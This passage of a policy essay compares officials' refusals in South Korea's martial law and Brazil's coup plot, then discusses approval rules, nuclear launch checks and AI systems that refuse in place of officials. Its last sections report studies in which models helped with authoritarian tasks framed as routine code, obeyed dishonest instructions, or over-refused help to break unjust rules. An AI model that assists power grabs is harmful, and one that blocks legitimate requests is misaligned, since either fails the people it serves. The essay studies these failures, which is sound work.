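At the Assembly, most commanders sent their troops but hesitated to use them against lawmakers. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, told prosecutors that the defense minister phoned him at least ten times to press for troops, according to The Korea Times (2024). The Constitutional Court found that Yoon then ordered Kwak to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, which Yoon denied. Kwak says he did not carry out the order. According to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025), one of his brigade commanders kept the live ammunition himself and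 told troops to avoid contact with civilians.

Other soldiers went to the National Election Commission, which Yoon accused of covering up election fraud. All seven lawyers in the counterintelligence command's legal office objected to seizing the commission's servers. Investigators from the command arrived but stalled with trivial activities. The Korea Times (2024) reports an allegation that when a major questioned the order, their commander beat him and forced him onto a bus. But other troops entered the commission's headquarters, took the staff's phones and filmed the computer systems.

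One military lawyer seems to have kept an army corps out of the operation. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young advised the 1st Corps that martial law was unconstitutional and that an order to set up a joint situation room with the police was therefore illegal. Won reports that the 1st Corps sent no troops, while other corps did. The corps may have differed in other ways, but this is some evidence that independent legal advice can lead a unit to refuse an order.

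Most of these officials carried out steps that looked like normal duties under martial law, such as moving troops and closing gates, but many balked at seizing politicians. This fits the premise that officials mainly refuse orders they recognize as unlawful. Their reluctance also made the arrests much harder to carry out than the deployments.

### What the South Korean courts decided

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on April 4, 2025. In the translation published as *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the judges credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police officers whose "performance of duties" was "passive". They did not accept this as an excuse for Yoon, because he had broken the law whether or not his orders succeeded. "Passive" is accurate, because few people openly defied an order, but many carried out orders slowly or did less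 than their superiors wanted, which was less risky for them.

Courts later punished many of the senior officials for what they had done before they hesitated. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* and The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) describe the two first-instance judgments that imposed the sentences below.

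| Official | Conduct | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon, president | Led the attempt | Life |
| Kim Yong-hyun, defense minister | Planned and directed the deployment | 30 years |
| Yeo In-hyung, counterintelligence commander | Tried to have politicians arrested | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo, commander of the capital's defense | Sent troops unarmed, but passed on an order to remove lawmakers | 15 years |
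| Cho Ji-ho, police chief | Closed off the Assembly | 12 years |
| Park An-su, army chief | Issued the decree, but banned the use of tasers and blank rounds | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-keun, special forces commander | Sent troops, but later gave consistent evidence against Yoon | 9 years |

Yoon's life sentence is under appeal. Prosecutors have asked the Seoul High Court for the death penalty, and the court is scheduled to rule on January 26, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026). In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for violating the cabinet's right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest.

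In February 2026, the court acquitted two other defendants, a retired colonel and a senior police official, because there was too little evidence that they knew about and shared the unconstitutional purpose. Requiring such evidence is fair to people who were deceived, but it also gives officials a reason to avoid asking what their orders are for.

Two of the best-known refusers are now defendants, accused of helping before they held back. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun won a medal for telling reinforcements not to cross a bridge to the Assembly. In August 2026 a second special counsel indicted him for sending troops in earlier that night and ordering them to remove lawmakers, even after the vote. *Hong Jang-won and Cho Sung-hyun Also Took Part in Insurrection* (Choi, 2026) reports that the same prosecutors charged Hong with telling his staff to set up contacts with military counterintelligence and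 the police. Hong's lawyer denied any discussion of sending staff to the joint investigation unit, as Herald Business' *First probe of former Joint Chiefs chairman since arrest warrant rejected* reports. The first special counsel had taken a different view of both men.

### The draft decree in Brazil

President Jair Bolsonaro, whose efforts to control Brazil's civil servants had met early resistance, lost the October 30, 2022, election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by less than two percentage points. In the following weeks, Bolsonaro and his allies discussed drafts of a decree to overturn the result.

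Police later found one version at the home of Bolsonaro's former justice minister. It declared a "state of defense" at the headquarters of the electoral court and set up a commission to review the election. Brazil's constitution does provide for a state of defense, which lets a president restrict some rights in a limited area to restore public order, subject to approval by Congress. According to Bolsonaro's aide Mauro Cid, who made a plea agreement, another version ordered the arrest of several senior figures. Cid said Bolsonaro cut the list to Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who headed the electoral court, but kept a call for new elections.

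Bolsonaro needed the armed forces for the decree. On December 7 he met the army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the navy commander, Almir Garnier, and an adviser read out the legal grounds. Freire Gomes testified that the grounds had not alarmed him at first because they rested on provisions of the constitution. The legal form therefore had some effect even on Freire Gomes, who went on to refuse.

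A week later the defense minister brought a draft to all three commanders. The air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, testified that he asked whether it would keep the elected president from taking office. The minister said nothing, and Baptista Junior refused the document and left. Freire Gomes also refused. Baptista Junior said that Freire Gomes had warned Bolsonaro that he might have to arrest him, while Freire Gomes remembered warning Bolsonaro only about the legal consequences.

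Both men said that emergency powers could not be used to overturn an election. They also had little reason to believe in fraud, because specialists from the armed forces had inspected the voting system and found none. Baptista Junior testified that Garnier, who had access to the same information, offered Bolsonaro the navy's troops. Garnier denied it. If Baptista Junior was right, political loyalty probably explains the difference between the commanders better than the wording of the decree does.

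In September 2025 a panel of Brazil's Supreme Court voted four to one to convict Bolsonaro of an attempted coup and related crimes, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. It sentenced Garnier to 24 years. The majority treated the drafts and the approaches to the commanders as part of the attempt, although Bolsonaro never signed a decree. Bolsonaro said he had only considered options within the constitution. The dissenting judge, Luiz Fux, thought that the court had no jurisdiction and that such discussions were at most preparation, which Brazilian law generally does not punish.

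### Conditions that help refusal spread

The two cases differed in how much time people had and how widely the refusals were known.

| | South Korea | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| How plain the illegality was | Martial law was a real power, but few people could think that it covered dragging out lawmakers | The decree used a real power, but the commanders knew that it was meant to undo an election |
| Public signal | The Assembly's vote, about two and a half hours after the declaration | The electoral court had announced the winner on election night and certified him on December 12 |
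| Time to decide | Minutes or hours | More than six weeks from the election to the last meeting |
| Reason to expect other refusals | Live broadcasts of the resistance, but little chance to confer | The commanders met together and could hear one another's answers |
| Penalty for refusing | Charges of disobedience, and allegedly a beating for one major | Dismissal and a campaign of abuse against the commanders |
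| Penalty for helping if the attempt failed | Prison for insurrection | Prison for an attempted coup |

A simple model combines the last two rows. Suppose an officer who refuses loses *R* if the attempt succeeds, and an officer who helps loses *C* if it fails. A purely self-interested officer refuses when the chance of failure is above *R*/(*R* + *C*). If *R* is 10 and *C* is 15, the officer refuses when that chance exceeds 40%. If courts double *C* to 30, the threshold drops to 25%.

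A refusal can also lead others to refuse by making failure seem more likely. Suppose five commanders will refuse once they think the chance of failure has reached 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% respectively. The chance starts at 20%, and each refusal the others hear about adds ten percentage points. The first commander's refusal raises the chance to 30%, which leads the second to refuse, and eventually all five do. But if the second commander's threshold is 35%, the process stops after one refusal. It also stops there if the other commanders don't hear about the first refusal.

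A public signal can make all five commanders in the example refuse at once. If a parliamentary vote raises the chance of failure to 60%, each commander refuses, whatever the others have done. The vote in Seoul probably worked partly in this way, and it also legally required the president to end martial law. Prospect's *How ordinary people stopped a coup in South Korea* traces the procedures for repealing martial law to the democracy movement, which grew after soldiers killed protesters in Gwangju in 1980.

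The model leaves out conscience, and some of these people might have refused whatever the odds. It also suggests that prosecuting people who changed their minds could discourage others from doing the same, because an officer who has already sent troops has less reason to stop if prison is likely either way. Courts can reduce this effect by giving people credit for turning back, as the South Korean court did to some extent for commanders who limited the use of force.

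### Where legal disguise stops working

The cases refute a strong version of the argument, which holds that officials will carry out nearly any order in proper legal form. Brazil is the better counterexample because two of the three commanders refused even though the draft decree cited a real constitutional power. The need to win over people who could refuse made a large difference.

But Bolsonaro could not hide the decree's purpose from the commanders, because he needed their support for the whole plan. A captain with a signed order to guard the electoral court's building would have known much less, as would a clerk who had to publish the decree. The commanders' refusals mattered partly because they came before anyone could send such orders down the chain of command.

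It seems fairly clear from these cases that legal cover works poorly on people who must understand the plan to help with it, and better on people who see only one ordinary-looking step. In Seoul, too, the police accepted a decree as grounds for closing the Assembly, and soldiers secured the election commission, but many people resisted the arrests because their purpose was obvious. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary had little need to ask any official for something as revealing as a list of politicians to arrest.

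A more convincing pretext might also have changed the result in Seoul. The constitution required an emergency comparable to war, and Yoon did not have one. On December 4, 2026, an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years for sending drones into North Korea to provoke it and create a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). If the North had attacked in response, an officer who received the same orders would have found it much harder to tell that they were unlawful.

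Yoon also made avoidable mistakes. Field commanders received instructions to occupy the Assembly but no details of how to do it, and the confusion gave them reasons to wait. GIGA concludes that a "less amateurish attempt" might have succeeded, especially because core military leaders were loyal to Yoon. It also notes that significant parts of the deployed units did comply.

### Failed attempts leave better records

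Cases like these make refusal look more common than it is. Suppose officials refuse in 20 of 100 attempted power grabs and comply in the other 80. If 75% of attempts fail when officials refuse, but only 10% fail when they comply, 15 attempts will fail with refusals and eight without. Someone who studied only those 23 failures would find refusals in 65% of them, although officials refused in just 20% of all attempts. This bias exists whenever refusal makes failure more likely and researchers study failures more than successes.

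Successful power grabs often leave little evidence of compliance, because an entrenched government rarely prosecutes the people who helped it. Many gradual power grabs never appear in lists of attempted coups, and the clerks who handle their routine paperwork, such as a judge's early retirement, do not testify before a constitutional court.

Even the records of failed attempts probably overstate how much people resisted. After an attempt fails, everyone involved has a reason to remember resisting, and a delay can look like principle, confusion or waiting to see who would win. The new charges against Hong and Cho Sung-hyun show how quickly the accepted account can be disputed. In Brazil, it was not until March 2024, more than a year after the army and air force commanders refused, that the public learned what they had told investigators. If the attempt had succeeded, they would probably never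 have given that testimony.

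## Designing approval rules for officials who tend to comply

The Brazilian commanders who refused to back a coup understood what the decree was for and could hear one another's answers. Lawmakers can try to ensure that human approvers also know the purpose of a request and can hear how other approvers respond. Otherwise, an approver might see only one request and one legal memo.

Suppose a law lets an interior ministry use an AI system that combines tax, phone and travel records to locate people, but only after five officials approve each search. If each official has a 20% chance of refusing an illegitimate search and they judge independently, at least one refuses 67% of the time. A minister who wants to track opposition organizers could still succeed in several ways:

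- False legal claim: the request cites an emergency law that does not cover the search, and the approvers believe it.
- Shared source: all five approvers rely on the same ministry lawyer or AI adviser.
- Replacement: the minister reassigns anyone who refuses.
- Unordered help: before anyone files a request, an eager official finds the organizers in another database that has no approval rule.
- Routine approval: the approvers handle 80 searches a day and stop reading them.

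### Major Hering's question

Nuclear weapons have some of the strictest approval procedures in any government. Almost every nuclear-armed country claims to have some form of two-person rule, according to War on the Rocks. Such a rule prevents anyone from carrying out a critical step alone.

The rule addresses a real danger. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports that Bruce Blair, a US missile officer in the 1970s, worked out how he could launch more than a hundred missiles without authorization. Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that past reforms, including the coded locks the United States has used since the 1960s, aimed to prevent accidents and stop rogue commanders.

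The two-person rule does not apply to the US president. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. A launch of land-based missiles works like this:

1. The president chooses a strike plan and reads out a code from a card, known as the "biscuit", to prove who is giving the order.
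2. The Pentagon's command center sends the missile crews a message of about 150 characters. It contains the plan, the launch time, and codes to authenticate the order and unlock the weapons.
3. Each crew compares the authentication code with one in its safe.
4. If the codes match, the two officers in the crew turn their keys together.

A missile crew can use matching codes to confirm that a launch order is genuine, but the message doesn't include a reason for it. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to join a missile crew, asked an instructor how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* recounts that Hering had assumed there were checks to stop one man from launching on a whim.

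The Air Force took Hering out of missile training and told him that the answer was beyond his "need to know". Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". He told a board of inquiry that his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders, but the board recommended his discharge. He had flown rescue missions in Vietnam and was expecting a promotion, but after two years of appeals he had to leave the Air Force. He became a long-haul truck driver and later a counselor for the Salvation Army. Decades later he told Slate that he had felt shame, although he thought he had acted properly, and that he would ask the question again.

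The Air Force had a serious reason to want crews who would launch without asking questions. An enemy that doubted they would launch might attack, and an officer in an underground bunker cannot assess the president's mental state. But Hering had not refused any order. By removing trainees who ask about the president's mental state, the Air Force selects crews who are less likely to refuse an order later.

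The voting system makes refusal by the crews even less effective. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and votes from any two crews are enough to launch (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*), so a launch could go ahead even if all six officers in the other three crews refused. If each officer had a 30% chance of refusing and they decided independently, they would stop the launch only about 20% of the time, compared with 97% if all ten officers had to agree. The low threshold presumably helps the missiles launch after an attack has disabled some crews.

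Higher-ranking officers have a better chance to object. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president asked for a strike without an obvious crisis, the officers receiving the call should ask for more information rather than simply say no. *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?* argues that the military would act only on a legal order that had been properly evaluated.

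Blair (2018) warns in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that a commander who first learns of a launch order when the Pentagon sends it directly to the crews would almost certainly be too late to stop it. Military lawyers have also approved the target plans in advance, so an order has some legal cover before the president has even chosen a plan. Senior officers therefore have the most influence before the order goes out, and only if the president talks to them. Greg Weaver, another official with experience of the launch system, worries more about an erratic president during a war, when it is easier to argue that a strike is lawful.

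### Adding a legal certificate

Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, propose requiring two more approvals before the United States uses nuclear weapons first. The defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could delegate this. The requirement would not apply during an enemy attack. A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in 2025 would instead have the defense secretary certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal.

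Requiring a certificate helps junior officers because they can tell whether a signature is missing, but not whether a strike is proportionate. Betts and Waxman argue that a law requiring certification would give officers firm legal grounds to resist an uncertified order.

South Korean law also required the responsible ministers' signatures for martial law, but the troops moved without those signatures. A signature rule therefore works much better if the equipment enforces it. Unlocking a missile, for instance, could require separate codes from the president and the certifying official. The ministry's AI system could likewise block any search that lacks five valid digital signatures.

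The certificate offers much less protection if the attorney general signs whatever the president wants. Blair thinks certification could become a rubber stamp unless lawyers set firm guidelines in advance. Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* is more pessimistic, because Justice Department lawyers apparently accepted the White House's factual claims about the boat strikes without question. The president also appoints both certifying officials and can quickly replace one who refuses, as Sally Yates's dismissal showed. Allowing a substitute to certify keeps the system working if an official is unreachable, but it also gives the president more people to ask for a certificate.

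A certificate from a compliant official could even make a bad order easier to carry out. Betts and Waxman intend the procedure partly to ensure that officers obey proper presidential orders. Officers who would have hesitated to launch on an uncertified order might not hesitate once the attorney general had certified it, much as a German official's formal objection ends once a superior confirms the order.

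### Who the approvers are

Most of these weaknesses come from choosing approvers who work for the person they are supposed to check. In the ministry example, suppose three of the five approvers work for the minister and share one legal opinion, while a court appoints the fourth and the parliamentary opposition appoints the fifth. The five people now provide only three independent judgments. If each judgment still has a 20% chance of leading to a refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is about 49%, compared with 67% if all five judged independently.

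If the minister can replace the three insiders until they comply, only the outsiders can stop the search, and the chance that it is stopped falls to 36%. But if the outsiders have enough time and information to raise their chances of refusing to 50% each, they stop the search 75% of the time. Two well-informed outsiders can therefore offer more protection than five insiders.

The best evidence for having different institutions appoint the approvers comes from Brazil, where resistance to Jair Bolsonaro's environmental policies succeeded in areas where several institutions had overlapping authority. This approach fails if one party controls every appointing institution, and Fidesz gradually gained control of many of Hungary's institutions. It can also cause deadlock when the institutions disagree for ordinary political reasons.

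Secure tenure protects approvers from replacement. Małgorzata Gersdorf's constitutional term eventually protected her position at Poland's Supreme Court, but US immigration judges have no comparable protection. An ordinary statute may not protect approvers enough, because a parliamentary majority can change it, for example by lowering their retirement age. Tenure also makes it harder to remove an approver who is incompetent or who blocks every request from a party they dislike. Letting a court remove approvers for proven misconduct would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

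An independent legal ruling can correct a false legal claim. The South Korean army corps that sent no troops had advice from its own military lawyer, so that case supports independent legal advice more than a formal outside ruling. Courts can also be wrong, as Slovenia's were when they upheld the erasure of residents for seven years. Requiring a ruling from an outside body would still leave all officials relying on a single source. It helps only if that body is harder for the leader to control than the source it replaces and can examine the facts. If a judge sees only the ministry's account of an emergency, the ruling will depend on whether that account is accurate.

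### Time, reasons and liability

Approvers who have to give written reasons may notice that they don't have any. Requiring written reasons should therefore make careless approval less common, though this claim rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. The closest evidence is the letters from prosecutors who resigned over the Eric Adams case, but they had already decided to object, so their letters cannot show that a duty to explain makes people more careful. Approvers can also use AI to write plausible reasons in seconds. They would find it harder to sign without thinking if they had to name the facts they checked and say what would have led them to refuse.

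Personal liability has somewhat better support, because Utrecht participants obeyed less when researchers told them they were legally responsible. The law would have to punish reckless approval without punishing honest refusal, or approvers would be in the same position as the soldier who risks prison by disobeying. If liability were too broad, capable people might avoid the job, or approvers might protect themselves by refusing lawful requests.

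A mandatory waiting period would give approvers time to consult a lawyer or one another. The colonel's questions in Seoul and the few hours in which US Justice Department leaders agreed to resign together suggest that even short delays can help, but these are only analogies because neither delay was mandatory. Waiting also achieves little if nobody uses the time, and any exception for emergencies gives a leader a reason to claim that there is an emergency. Knight-Boyle raises this problem for the certification proposals, because somebody would have to decide whether an enemy attack was under way. For the ministry's system, the law could allow emergency searches for 24 hours and then require full approval to continue, but the minister may be able to do everything he or she wants within that time.

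Routine approval is harder to prevent, because even secure, independent people get bored. In Anthropic's test of coding approvals, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A ministry could limit how many searches each official approves in a day, and show officials the whole operation instead of asking about one search at a time. Auditors could also occasionally insert an obviously improper request to see who notices. These measures are based on evidence from software work, which cannot show how well they would work in a ministry.

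### Letting outsiders see

Telling a legislature or court about a request lets people who do not depend on the leader object, though it also makes leaks of legitimate secrets more likely. The South Korean Assembly's vote against martial law was binding, but a vote without legal force can achieve much less. *Hold Fast* (Curlee, 2026) recounts that the House (215 to 208) and Senate (50 to 48) voted in June 2026 to withdraw US troops from the war with Iran. The war continued because the resolution was not legally binding. In December 2025, by contrast, the Supreme Court prevented the president from sending National Guard troops into Chicago. An approval law should therefore say what the legislature or court can stop and how quickly it has to act.

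Logs are especially useful for detecting officials who help a leader without being ordered to, because they can record what officials do before anyone asks for approval. If a tax official looks up the owner of an opposition newspaper, an auditor can notice that the official has no assigned case to justify the search. Forethought proposes that AI developers review logs alongside each user's role and duties, and a government could do the same. The log has to cover every system the official might use, not only the one with an approval rule. Someone outside the ministry should hold a copy, since a leader could otherwise delete the record or use it to identify officials who resist.

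Protected reporting helps when an official knows about abuse that is missing from the log or recorded inaccurately. In the survey experiment with Brazilian civil servants, credible reporting channels encouraged open resistance, at least in hypothetical situations. The channel has to lead outside the chain of command, because an official who reports a minister's scheme to the minister's own inspector may just alert the minister. The main drawbacks are mistaken reports and leaks.

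| Remedy | Failures it mainly addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers from different institutions | Shared source, replacement | Resistance in Brazil | Deadlock |
| Protected tenure | Replacement | Polish judges compared with US immigration judges | Bad approvers are hard to remove |
| Legal ruling from outside the chain of command | False legal claim | Mixed: legal advice helped in South Korea, but Slovenian courts erred for years | Time and access to secrets |
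| Written reasons | False legal claim, routine approval | Mostly argument | Paperwork, which AI can complete |
| Personal liability | Routine approval, careless acceptance of legal claims | Utrecht experiments | Refusal of lawful requests |
| Mandatory delay | False legal claim | Analogies from Seoul and Washington | Slow response in real emergencies |
| Notice to a legislature or court | False legal claim, replacement | Worked in Seoul, failed in Congress | Leaks and partisan obstruction |
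| Logging | Unordered help, routine approval | Argument only | Privacy and security risks |
| Protected reporting | Unordered help, false legal claim | Brazilian survey experiment | Leaks and mistaken reports |

No single remedy covers all five failures, and some remedies depend on others. Written reasons matter more when an outsider reads them, and a waiting period is more useful when approvers cannot lose their jobs during it. The ministry's system would probably protect people better with two tenured outsiders who have access to the evidence, and an outside auditor who holds the logs, than with five more ministry officials.

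### Speed and unelected vetoes

Requiring more approvals can also stop a government from doing its job. Suppose each approver mistakenly refuses 2% of lawful searches. If every approver must agree, five independent approvers would block nearly 10% of those searches, and ten would block 18%. Letting a search proceed when four of the five agree would reduce mistaken blocks to about 0.4%. But if each approver has only a 20% chance of refusing an illegitimate search, the same change would reduce the chance of stopping one from 67% to 26%. Improving a few approvers' judgment is usually better than adding more people.

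In *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, Whitlark (2019) argues that extra approvals for a nuclear launch would cause dangerous delays. If enemies doubted that the United States could respond in time, they might be more willing to attack. Whitlark would rather have defense and legal officials discuss possible uses of force with Congress in peacetime. These discussions could expose a bad plan early, but they would not stop a president who ignored them.

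The argument from speed is strong when missiles are already on the way and the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. It is much weaker for a first strike without a crisis. Kehler himself expects the command center to take time to ask questions in that case. Few uses of the ministry's AI system would be as urgent as nuclear retaliation, so most could wait a day for approval.

Critics also object that unelected approvers could overrule an elected leader. Knight-Boyle considers even the defense secretary's veto over a nuclear order constitutionally and democratically problematic. Another bill, from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, avoids the problem by requiring approval from elected representatives in Congress before a first strike. But Blair notes that Congress might take too long or give an authorization that the president later misuses.

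For less urgent powers, a refusal could suspend the action instead of ending it. If one of the five approvers refused a search, the case could go to a court, which would have 48 hours to decide. The approver could then force a review but not set policy. This resembles remonstration, except that the objection goes to an outside body instead of the official's superiors. Honest mistakes would also do less harm, since the court could overrule them. An approver who dislikes the government could still cause delays, so the law should limit the approval requirement to especially dangerous powers, such as detention, domestic military force and mass surveillance.

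### Proposals for government AI

Current US policy reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans, and President Joe Biden and China's leader Xi Jinping endorsed the same principle in 2024. Dumbacher, who worked on the commitment, describes it as a safeguard against handing the decision to AI. The commitment does guard against this, but one president could still decide alone while everyone else obeys. A general rule that requires a human in the loop has the same gap.

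Forethought's 2025 report offers two ways to divide control over autonomous weapons. One is to require several people to approve orders to a large group of weapons, with more approvers for bigger changes in objectives. The other is to have junior officers each control a few weapons, so that a general would need their help to command many. Senior approvers would understand more of the plan, but a head of state might easily replace them. Hundreds of junior officers are harder to replace, but they could be as poorly informed as missile crews. Using both would make more sense than relying on either alone, at least for operations inside the country.

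Forethought's later article puts more weight on oversight from outside the executive. It proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use that would legally count as federal records. AI systems would automatically flag suspicious behavior to congressional committees or to courts like those that secretly review US intelligence surveillance. National security staff could report problems to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would have more capacity to investigate. The article also suggests limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command.

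These proposals would make replacement and help that no one ordered harder to hide, but flags and audits may come after the harm is done, so the proposals work best alongside approvals that take effect beforehand. Forethought accepts that its rules may slow the government's adoption of AI and prefers safeguards that slow it only slightly, because a democracy also has to compete with foreign rivals.

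A safeguard's legal form also affects how easily it can be removed. In the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. Forethought hopes to put stronger rules into the defense and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass each year. Congress's record on nuclear launch rules is not encouraging. In 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the first hearing on nuclear launch authority by either chamber's foreign affairs committee since 1976. More than a year after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Congress had still not written a launch procedure into law, according to Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022).

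A determined leader with a loyal majority may be able to remove even a statutory safeguard. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that some leaders would seriously consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity appeared. Removing a safeguard also takes effort and may alert people to the plan. This is a reasonable case for adopting these rules early, while a leader who wants to remove them would still have to explain why.

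## AI systems that refuse in place of officials

Approval rules can cover only a few especially dangerous powers, because a ministry that needed several signatures for everything could not get its work done. AI systems may take over much of the remaining work, such as checking permits, drafting orders and updating registers. The officials who used to do that work could have refused an order. One proposal is to train the AI systems to refuse in their place.

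### Two standards for refusing

In a 2025 article, Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues proposed law-following AI, systems designed to refuse illegal actions even when instructed to take them. Such a system would be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. They think this matters most in settings such as government, where AI agents should comply with at least the core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They don't expect programmers to translate statutes into code, because language models can already read and reason about laws written in ordinary language.

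This design is attractive mainly because the standard comes from outside the AI company. Legislatures make the law in public and voters can change it, so a refusal based on law is easier to defend than one based on a developer's values. A court can also check whether the refusal was right.

Under this design, someone still has to decide what the law is. If an AI system treated the President's legal opinions as settled law, as federal employees now have to, a president could stop its refusals by issuing a memo. If it relied on its own reading of the law, it might block programs that courts would later uphold. Developers could avoid both problems by having it refuse only plainly illegal acts, but then it would still carry out well-disguised illegal orders, as happens under the rules for soldiers.

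Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets a broader standard, because its "many hands" instruction and its tests of legitimacy apply even where the law permits an act. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, because rules do not cover every situation. They accept that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, which matters here because a power-seeker with a plausible story is likely to try to manipulate a model's judgment. They also keep a few absolute prohibitions.

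The choice between these designs repeats the postwar argument over legal positivism and whether valid law settles what a person should do. Hart held that it does not, and law-following AI is compatible with his view because a system that refuses every illegal act can still refuse some legal ones. Developers could therefore treat the law as a minimum and add legitimacy tests. The designs conflict only over legal acts, and the table applies them to some earlier cases.

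| Instruction | If the AI refuses only illegal acts | If it also judges legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Help remove lawmakers so that they cannot vote (South Korea) | Refuses | Refuses |
| Delete residents from a register under an unpublished circular (Slovenia) | Probably complies, since the courts upheld the circular for seven years | More likely to refuse, because the ministry acted in secret |
| Process judges' early retirement under a new statute (Hungary) | Probably complies until a court rules against the statute | Might refuse if it knows about the government's other steps |
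| Close a program that an elected government campaigned against | Complies if the closure is lawful | Should comply, but might wrongly refuse |

Legitimacy tests could catch more of the gradual power grabs, but only if the model has access to enough of the plan. They also depend on the model having sound values. The judges who sentenced Leo Katzenberger to death felt free to go beyond the statutes, and a model with bad values and the same freedom could do similar harm in thousands of offices.

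### Authoritarian requests presented as technical work

In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested how five leading models responded to authoritarian requests. Its 138 scenarios were based on how authoritarians have gained and kept power, and included building a mass surveillance system and searching a company's user data for its critics. The requests came at six levels of difficulty, from plain requests to ones that looked like ordinary software tasks. Other language models graded the responses on a five-point scale, where a score of at least four meant the model had refused or meaningfully resisted.

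Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. All five complied slightly more often when the requests were worded euphemistically.

The differences between models almost disappeared when Hall asked for a routine change to software with an openly authoritarian purpose, and all five complied nearly every time. For example, GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database, and Opus 4.6 added logging to a system that gave worse answers to people it had identified as critics of a company.

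These tasks resemble the work of the Slovenian officials who updated the register, since each request was for one ordinary step. But the models had an advantage over those officials because the code showed the purpose of the whole system, which a real power-seeker would probably hide better.

Hall concludes that models cannot yet evaluate the systems they help to build. That explains many of the results, but not all. In one case Opus 4.6 flagged a significant concern and made the change anyway, much as the Utrecht participants carried out instructions they considered unfair. Better awareness of context would not be enough to prevent this kind of compliance.

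The test has some limits. Hall had not yet compared the automated grades with human ones, and the models ran without the background instructions a government office would give them. Developers have released newer models since March, so current rates may differ.

Not every model should refuse everything that sounds authoritarian. Hall points out that a request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could come from a normal administrator or from a censor, and the model often cannot tell which.

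Hall had no human comparison group, but a 2025 experiment in *Nature* by Nils Köbis and colleagues did. Participants could earn more if an agent misreported a result for them, such as a die roll. The agent was either another person or a language model, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, roughly 25% to 40% of the human agents obeyed, while each model obeyed in a clear majority of cases. Explicitly forbidding that kind of cheating made the models obey dishonest instructions less often, but usually didn't stop them completely.

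The models in the *Nature* study are now old, and cheating at dice is very different from helping with a coup. The human agents also had only a stranger's instructions, with no superior in the room. Nearly all the Utrecht participants complied when an experimenter was present, so the *Nature* result does not establish that officials refuse more often than AI systems do. It is still a good reason to test a model before assuming that it is as scrupulous as the person it replaces.

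### Refusing to help people break unjust rules

A model can also help a power-seeker by refusing too much. Suppose a South Korean lawmaker had asked an AI system on the night of martial law how to get past the police into the National Assembly. A model that treated the decree as binding would have refused, making the vote to end martial law slightly less likely.

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied this kind of mistake in *Blind Refusal*. They used an AI model to write 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule. Some of the rules were fair, and those requests served as a control group. In the other cases, the rule was unjust, its makers had no authority to impose it, somebody had applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords. The researchers then gave the requests to 18 model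 versions from seven families.

The models gave usable help with only 24.6% of requests to break defective rules, compared with 4.2% for fair ones. They declined the rest of the requests about defective rules, sometimes with a flat refusal and sometimes with sympathy or general information that didn't solve the problem. They helped most often when the rule came from an illegitimate authority, but even then only 32.9% of the time.

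Some of these refusals may have been reasonable. Another model classified about 70% of the unhelpful responses as mentioning a separate harm, such as physical danger or legal trouble for the user. The researchers suspect this figure is too high. The models still declined 59.6% of the requests that needed no dangerous knowledge.

In 56.5% of their refusals, the models discussed why a rule might not deserve obedience, although human reviewers thought the judging model counted such discussion too generously. In Hall's coding tasks, a model sometimes noticed a problem and helped anyway. In both studies, recognizing that something was illegitimate did not reliably change what the model did.

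The results for individual models also suggest that a high refusal rate is a poor measure of judgment. GPT-5.4 resisted all of Hall's direct requests, but it helped with only about 10% of the requests to break defective rules. Grok 4 complied with half of Hall's direct requests. It helped people break 58% of the defective rules, but also 33.5% of the fair ones. The simplest explanation is that GPT-5.4 refuses most requests that sound improper, while Grok 4 refuses much less often in general. Pattison and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini engaged most consistently with whether a rule was legitimate, but no model helped people break most of the defective rules while refusing to help them break the fair ones.

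### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

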